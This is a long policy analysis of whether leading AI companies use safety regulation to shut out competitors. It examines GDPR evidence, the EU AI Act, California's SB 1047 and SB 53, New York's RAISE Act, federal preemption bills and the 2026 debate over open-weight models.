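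Concentration changed less among companies that track people through mobile apps. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compares these companies in 2017 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, concentration rose from 0.112 to 0.115. With more weight given to popular apps, it fell slightly, from 0.071 to 0.067. Comparing two years cannot separate the law's effect from other changes over the period, but the figures do not suggest that the GDPR concentrated this market in a few companies.

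The evidence on young companies is stronger. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews research comparing venture investment in the EU and the United States. After enforcement of the EU's privacy rules began, the number of deals for European technology companies fell by 26 percent relative to the United States, and early-stage companies were among the worst affected. The comparison overstates the loss if some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States. Another study compared British industries that the data regulator watched closely with those it watched less. In the closely watched industries, 12 percent fewer companies entered and 13 percent more left, relative to the others.

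*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 5,790 sites subject to the law, found that small websites suffered too. But the effect on usage did not shrink steadily as sites got bigger, even though a simple fixed cost would be expected to produce that pattern.

Surveys of company spending also suggest that the cost was not fixed. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* gives a typical range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies to $70 million, about 41 times as much, for large ones. Large companies still spent a smaller share of their revenue if that revenue was more than 41 times as high, as it often would be, but the gap was much narrower than in the table above.

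The total cost also depends on how much of a company's work the rule affects. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. They estimated that the GDPR made data 22 percent more expensive for European companies but raised their total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data was a small part of their spending. A rule about training AI models would affect an AI developer's main business, so the cost could be a much larger share of its budget.

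The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, from Google to a small online shop. It is a good guide to the effects of a law that places heavy duties on everyone who develops or uses AI, and it suggests that such a law would hurt small and new companies. It is a much poorer guide to a law that covers only a handful of frontier developers, since the small companies that suffered under the GDPR would be exempt.

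Websites seem to have preferred large suppliers partly because they looked like the safer legal choice, and the same might happen even under a narrow law. A bank choosing between an AI company that a regulator has inspected and an exempt one that nobody has inspected may choose the inspected one. An exemption could therefore lose a small company some cautious customers, even though it would save the company the cost of compliance.

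### Amodei's reply to Gavin Baker

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that several people he trusted had told him Dario Amodei had said, in effect, that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Fortune. Baker later thanked someone else in the discussion for "setting the record straight", but added that many people found the story believable because it matched Amodei's public messages. The quotation is poor evidence because it is second-hand and the company denies it, and people's readiness to believe it doesn't make it stronger.

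Amodei claimed that Anthropic's regulatory proposals slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. As evidence, he said that California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had objected to a lower threshold in an earlier bill. He also said that Anthropic wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. He had used the SB 53 example the previous October in his answer to Sacks, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), where he also said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

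If that is so, it seriously weakens Sacks's accusation, because a company that wanted a law to crush start-ups would not ask legislators to exempt them. Amodei also pointed out that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, and that harming them would make no sense. This is true, but it also means that Anthropic gave up nothing by exempting them and protected its own sales, so the exemption is weak evidence of generosity. The competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear are other companies that train large models, and the exemption would not cover any that earned more than $500 million.

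His claim that such rules hold back the leading firms is also doubtful where the cost is mainly paperwork. Fortune put Anthropic's annualized revenue that month at $65 billion. A $5 million compliance bill would be less than 0.01 percent of that and would not slow the company down.

Mandatory testing is different because it can delay a product. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, each month of waiting for a government test would cost its developer more than $800 million. A rule that makes only the leading firms wait would hurt them badly and give everyone else time to catch up. Amodei's argument is much stronger for rules of this kind, provided that the other firms are free to continue.

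That freedom has a limit, because Amodei said he supported the testing of open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier". An open model would therefore face the heaviest duties only once it became a serious competitor to Anthropic. The threshold alone doesn't show the motive behind it. A suspicious reader will see it as regulatory capture, but a sincere regulator would choose the same threshold if models become more dangerous as they become more capable. Better evidence would be what the tests require and whether a safe enough open model could pass them.

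Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait a long time for approval, and that China would not impose the same limits on itself. The point about delay is a good one, because a start-up may run out of money while it waits, whereas a large company loses sales. How much this matters again largely depends on whether small companies would need approval. McCune makes a similar complaint about military contracts, which he says can take 18 to 24 months to win, longer than most start-ups can survive.

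Jeremy Kahn, who wrote the Fortune article, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them must obey food safety rules. He accepted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it's a poor match for frontier AI. Opening a restaurant costs much less than opening a laboratory that trains frontier models, so thousands of people will keep trying. Losing one or two competitors matters far more in a market that has only a few.

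According to Sacks, Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Amodei called this a false choice, arguing that AI concentrates power with or without regulation because it needs so many chips, and that open weights merely shift some of that power to whoever owns the most of them. He is right that publishing a model does not give anyone the means to train the next one. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and customers can rent the computing they need from many suppliers. Open weights therefore do more for competition among companies that use AI than among those that build it.

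### What the investors stand to gain

Venture firms have the same interest as Ng, because the start-ups they partly own can build on free models instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that AI was central to many of the start-ups in which Andreessen invests. When Andreessen warned that lobbyists were trying to suppress open source, he was also on the board of Meta, the largest company then releasing open models. His warning could have come from financial interest as easily as from conviction, which is the distinction he drew between "bootleggers" and "Baptists".

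Investors who own part of a leading laboratory have the opposite interest, and the two sides argued publicly in March 2024. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company on X. Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source, and Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project.

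Andreessen replied that if AI was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI should have had wartime security, with strict vetting for everyone from the chief executive to the cook. He saw no sign of it. His reply exposed the weakness of the comparison, since few people who make it act as if they believe it. But poor security is also a reason to improve security, and it does not show that open release is safe, since a badly guarded secret is still harder to obtain than a file that anyone can download.

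Both men took the position that suited their investments, but Lonsdale did not, so an investor's holdings don't reliably predict what he will say.

The investors have also spent money on politics. McCune complains that large philanthropic networks, and established companies that want to hold back competitors, fund groups that use "doomsday scenarios" to shape laws. He says this is why Andreessen Horowitz built its own political programme. In August 2025 the firm helped to launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wanted a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. It began with more than $100 million in commitments, and its other main backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

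Anthropic's gift is consistent with Sacks's accusation, since the company was paying to promote regulation, but it is equally consistent with sincere concern. Brockman's support for Leading the Future is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's claim in 2023 that the heads of the leading AI companies were bootleggers who wanted the government to regulate their industry. Two years later Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was helping Andreessen fund a campaign against state regulation.

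## Where large firms stood on AI safety laws

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft mostly tried to stop or weaken the general safety laws proposed in Europe, California and New York. Anthropic is the main exception, and only for some of the laws. If the other four firms had wanted these laws as a barrier against competitors, they would likely have supported them.

A company can oppose one bill and still want another that suits it better, so the contents of each law matter too. Legislators have used three measures to decide which developers to cover: the computing power used to train a model (counted in arithmetic operations), the cost of that training, and the developer's annual revenue.

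### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act's strictest duties were for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators then had to decide how to treat general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. TIME revealed the paper in June 2023 and reported that Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to move the burden of compliance from the makers of such models to the businesses that used them. The draft that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

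On 24 May 2023, eight days after proposing a licensing agency to the Senate, Altman said in London that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. His warning about the Act was compatible with his support for licensing, because he wanted licences for powerful future models and the Act would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. Still, he was keener on licensing, for which no rules had yet been written, than on the Act.

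Small companies lobbied as well. Wei, Ezell and colleagues report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the open-weight developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of binding rules. According to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey by a critic who wants stronger regulation, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had persuaded their governments to resist binding rules.

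Three months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and kept the weights of its new flagship model private. Legislators who had protected Mistral as an open European alternative to large American firms had reason to feel foolish, though its complaint about the burden of the Act may still have been right.

The final Act, in force since August 2024, sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also write technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model, unless they publish the weights under a free and open licence. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents, with no exemption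 for open licences.

Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, Llama 3.1, shows where that line falls. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost four times the European threshold. The Act therefore puts heavy duties on the best-funded open models and light ones on the rest. Altman had described roughly this arrangement to senators, but OpenAI had not lobbied for it in Brussels. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled companies trying to raise the computing threshold and widen the open-source exemption, which would have freed more models from the Act's duties.

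In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Companies that had fought the rules accepted them once they were law, as one would expect of firms that can afford to comply.

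### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, the bill that most alarmed defenders of open models. Its final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Llama 3.1 would have fallen well below the first threshold. The bill would have required developers of covered models to write and publish a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

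The shutdown duty was the first problem for open models. The original text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model together with its copies and derivatives on any computer in a person's possession. Critics read this as a duty to switch off copies that strangers had downloaded, which is impossible, so the duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model. Amendments then removed the problem by limiting the duty to training runs, models and copies that the developer itself controlled. In August 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned that a "kill switch" would deter developers from open models.

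Responsibility for modified copies was harder to settle. At first, the original developer remained responsible no matter how much others changed its model. A June amendment shifted responsibility to anyone who used at least a quarter of the original computing power to modify the model. The final version set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. This protected small companies that adapted other people's models, but left the original developer responsible for modified copies below the threshold.

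Suppose a company spent $150 million training a model and published the weights, and a criminal then spent $2,000 removing the safeguards and used the result to attack a power grid. Under the final bill, the criminal's version would have counted as a derivative of the company's model. A court deciding whether the company was liable would have considered whether it took reasonable care before release, and whether the model materially helped the attacker or only repeated public information. If the company had broken its duties, the state could have fined it up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for a second violation.

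A careful company would therefore have had to test what its model could do after someone retrained it for harmful use, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. If the retrained model proved dangerous, the company could have kept the weights private or left the dangerous knowledge out of the model, a technique that had barely been tested at the time. The developer of an equally capable closed model could have sold access and monitored it for abuse. So even the amended bill would have made open release riskier than closed release for developers of the most expensive models. The difference reflected the greater danger of releasing a harmful model openly, but it would still have burdened companies that wanted to publish one.

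This gave closed developers a reason to support the bill, yet OpenAI opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should deal with such risks. Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that it was under consideration.

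*AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* classes Google and Meta as opponents of California's SB 1047, and reports that Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta as having "Concerns". Meta said the bill would endanger the open models that small businesses relied on. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups and open-source developers, though the bill did not cover start-ups that spent less than $100 million on training a model. Microsoft took little part in the public debate, and trade groups representing the large AI companies opposed the bill. Elon Musk endorsed it, though it could have either protected or burdened his own AI company.

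Anthropic first said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators then made the bill milder by adopting several of the company's requests, including tighter limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was "not certain of this". The survey lists the company's position as neutral, though people often count it as support.

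Mozilla asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that a few large companies were already closing off AI and that the bill would speed this up, harm open-source developers and make AI less safe. Google and OpenAI, two of those companies, also opposed the bill, which is inconsistent with the idea that the large firms were behind it. Mozilla could still have been right about the bill's effects, because large firms may misjudge their interests or dislike a rule that hurts others more than them.

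Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which protected small developers. Newsom objected that this threshold could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener wrote a second bill based on their report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025.

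AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a rich company cannot avoid this category by training models through a small subsidiary. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally.

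Amodei's statement that this law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue is only partly correct. A company below that level that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a short report with each new model, including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects its safety staff if they report certain dangers.

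These duties are light, and a company can include the report in the model card it probably publishes anyway, so Amodei's mistake makes little difference to the cost of compliance. He was more accurate in a January 2026 essay. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes him praising the exemption of "smaller companies unlikely to produce frontier models". Such companies have no duties because they never reach the computing threshold. Frazier adds that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the work of compliance, but he gives no figures.

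SB 53 removed most of the problems that SB 1047 posed for open-weight developers. It has no shutdown duty, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* that it does not make developers liable for what happens downstream. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so a frontier developer must issue its report by the time it releases them. But the security provisions cover only unreleased weights, and a company that adapts someone else's open model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

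The law's opening findings state that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". Critics who fear that the thresholds will fall over time can cite that sentence. But a state department can only recommend new definitions after hearing from the open-source community and others, and the legislature would have to pass them.

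Anthropic supported California's SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three more, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. OpenAI opposed it and wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. After the bill passed the legislature, Meta called it a step in the right direction. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that the law took some account of start-ups, but thought that regulating how companies develop AI could entrench the biggest ones.

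The Assembly committee listed the late changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped medium-sized companies. They also dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. The largest companies gained most from the removal of the audits, since they would have had to undergo them. A firm that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would have asked for the opposite changes.

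### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required them to have a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

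It also counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if training the copy cost more than $5 million. The duties still applied only to developers whose total spending had passed $100 million, though the clause looked threatening to small developers, who often use distillation to catch up cheaply.

The large companies again left much of the opposition to trade groups. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* lists among the opponents the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta, and Tech:NYC, which represents those three and Microsoft. Meta and IBM's AI Alliance also opposed the bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it, partly because large fines for technical violations might endanger smaller companies. That worry was misplaced given the $100 million threshold, and it is odd for a leading company to defend small competitors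 against a safety law when critics accuse it of using such laws against them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The heavier duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law. OpenAI thus accepted in New York much of what it had opposed in California a few months earlier, perhaps because following the same rules in one more state added very little burden.

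| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Effect on open weights | Position of large firms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Less paperwork below the threshold, no exemption above it | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied to weaken it | In force since 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developer stayed responsible for cheaply modified copies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic neutral | Vetoed, 2024 |
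| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | A report on release, no liability for copies | Anthropic supported; OpenAI opposed | Signed, 2025 |
| RAISE Act | At first $100 million in training costs, later $500 million in revenue | Distilled models counted at first, but only for big spenders | Trade groups opposed; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Signed in weaker form, 2025 |

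### Capture by weaker rules

In Stigler's account, an industry captures its regulator to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as any policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence, including a rule that is too weak or never passes. Between January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, among them congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

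Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought the companies had not yet made enough money from their products to bother building barriers against competitors. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staff member came closest to the critics' theory, suggesting that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them.

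According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted voluntary safety plans as best practice. The law made such plans compulsory. Anthropic therefore supported a rule that required its largest competitors to do what it was already doing. That may give Anthropic a small advantage over Meta or xAI, but none over start-ups that the law doesn't cover.

The experts most often mentioned influence over which questions politicians consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by direct lobbying in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Wei and colleagues also cite a count that found industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. They observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, the public record on these bills understates the companies' opposition.

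The study is limited because the researchers interviewed only seventeen experts, found some of them through personal referrals, and asked for opinions about activity that mostly happens out of sight. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured at that point. Wei and colleagues were also suspicious of accusations of capture from companies, and named Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun among their examples.

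The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that an analysis of news articles found 27 patterns of corporate capture, similar to methods used by tobacco, drug and oil companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It adds that large firms have often used existing rules to their advantage.

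A more plausible version of the critics' fear is that a large firm may oppose a law, lose, and then help write its details. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that legislators who don't understand a technology have to ask those who do, and that the people with the expertise mostly work for the dominant companies. Small and open developers have fewer people available to advise legislators.

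### Attempts to override state laws

From 2025 the companies put much of their effort into preemption, which meant replacing state laws with a single federal rule or, in some cases, with nothing. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium on state laws that year, according to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*. Lobbyists for Amazon and Microsoft also worked for preemption, while Anthropic opposed it.

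OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors who accused large firms of seeking regulation all favored federal preemption of state AI laws. One reasonable argument for preemption, which Andreessen Horowitz gives, is that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow, particularly for a small company. But a moratorium without a federal law to replace the state ones would also have freed the largest developers from SB 53.

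President Trump made the next attempt, with a December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy and a set of recommendations to Congress the following March, both listed in *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS. States kept passing laws anyway. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

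The draft was gentler on small developers than California's law. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue could count as frontier developers under the draft, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only to the heavier duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The head of one safety group, quoted by ArcaMax, objected that it did too little to justify taking power away from the states.

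On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its duties grew with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor saying that it focused on only a "handful of companies". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor.

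On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Adam Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". A general request like OpenAI's is hard to treat as evidence for or against the lobbying claim, because whether a law shuts out competitors depends on its terms.

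In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating among lawmakers. It was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that outside evaluators would have checked companies' models but could have certified themselves, with no official standards to meet. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have had to consider the harm to the developer from blocking it. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, although Anthropic had opposed preemption the year before.

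Hashim wants strong regulation and criticized the draft angrily, but he acknowledged that it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on company security. He thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a hostile government. That is a reasonable guess, since the government had restricted Anthropic's models in June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

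Anthropic is the company most often accused of regulatory capture, and the draft is probably the best single document for judging it, because Anthropic wrote the draft and had not meant the public to see it. The provisions Hashim describes would have made it harder for the government to stop a leading developer from releasing a model. They are some evidence of capture, but of the kind that most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared, in which a company obtains a weak rule for itself.

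### The bills of December 2026

On 19 November, the Democratic representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and their Republican colleague Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stricter laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A fuller draft of the act followed in early December, when Schiff introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act. By then Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support.

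*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which goes against the position OpenAI, Google and Meta took in 2025 and against Anthropic's October draft.

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act differ in how much power they give the regulator. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. As under SB 1047, this liability could burden open-weight developers more than closed ones.

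The MONITOR Act would require approval before developers could release an advanced model. Of the three bills, it is closest to what Altman requested in May 2023, and it raises the same problem, that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. In the week Schiff introduced it, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Their appeal was general, and OpenAI's record in Brussels and Sacramento is a reason to wait for its letters on the actual bills before judging its position.

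## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

In 2023 LeCun and Andreessen accused the leading AI companies of lobbying for a ban on open models. This accusation is narrower than the charge that the companies want favourable rules, and easier to check, because proving it requires evidence that a company asked for a ban. In July 2026 the leading closed-model companies had to take a public position amid reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models.

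### What Amodei asked for before July 2026

Anthropic's critics often quote Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses about open source. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Amodei said that nobody considers small and medium-sized open models seriously dangerous, and that the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited". He worried about larger ones, and said that the growth of open models was "going down a very dangerous path", since a model released without controls is "entirely out of your hands". He suggested challenging supporters of open release to find guardrails that users could not easily remove. He also thought companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before giving it away should have different obligations from small developers.

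Another of Amodei's answers could have led to a ban, though he did not ask for one. Blumenthal asked whether the law should require developers to be able to shut a system down. Amodei agreed, saying that tests would probably miss a danger at least once, so there had to be a way to recall a model. A strict recall requirement would have prevented the open release of any model it covered, like the shutdown requirement that critics saw in the first draft of SB 1047. Amodei did not mention open models in that answer and may not have been thinking of them.

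The two academics who testified beside him, neither of whom had a closed model to protect, were at least as severe. Yoshua Bengio repeated Hinton's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if such bombs were software. Stuart Russell compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and thought the seller should bear some of the liability.

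In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine models above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

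The essay's section on regulation does not mention open models, but two of its proposals would be hard to apply to them. One is the power to reverse a release. The other is that developers of advanced models should have strong security to protect their weights. The security provision in California's SB 53 covers only unreleased weights, but Amodei did not include that limit, so a law that copied his wording literally would forbid developers from publishing the weights of these models.

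In 2023 he had been somewhat pessimistic about timing, telling the senators that models would probably create serious biological risks within two to three years. Almost three years later, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those of hacking, which had already arrived.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was reportedly discussing a ban on Chinese open models with a small group of advisers (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The aims were to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead.

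On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models. Bessent also threatened sanctions against foreign companies that used distillation to copy American models, which he called theft.

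Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In June, Anthropic had written to the Senate Banking Committee, accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack against it. The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI and Google had made similar accusations against Chinese developers.

Closed-model companies were telling officials that their competitors' products were dangerous or stolen while those officials considered banning those products. This is the best evidence for the claim that the companies wanted a ban, but no published document shows that either company went beyond these warnings to request one. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for evaluating new models but did not explain how that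 framework would treat open ones.

### The open letter of 24 July

Two days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic never did. The letter had 77 signatories by 28 July, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

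The letter does not mention China, although Chinese models were the reason for it. Its signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They say competition among developers then lowers costs and spreads the benefits, and that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

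The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control released weights and modified copies are hard to trace. They think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Like Mozilla's signatories in 2023, they also think openness may make AI safer. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

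They also defend distillation, which Willison called the one surprising note in the letter. They describe it as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want narrow legal and commercial remedies. The passage does not specify which kinds of distillation are unlawful, so OpenAI could sign it without withdrawing its complaints.

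Most signatories had a commercial reason to sign the letter, so it is no more disinterested than Anthropic's warnings. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted, benefits from every additional model that creates demand for them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Companies such as Replit build their products on other people's models, and Replit's president said Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Meta and Mistral had released their own open models.

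Google and OpenAI stand out because both mostly sell access to closed models, and a ban would have removed some of their cheap competitors. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Embarrassment may also have played a part, because the absence of the three leading laboratories had become the main news about the letter.

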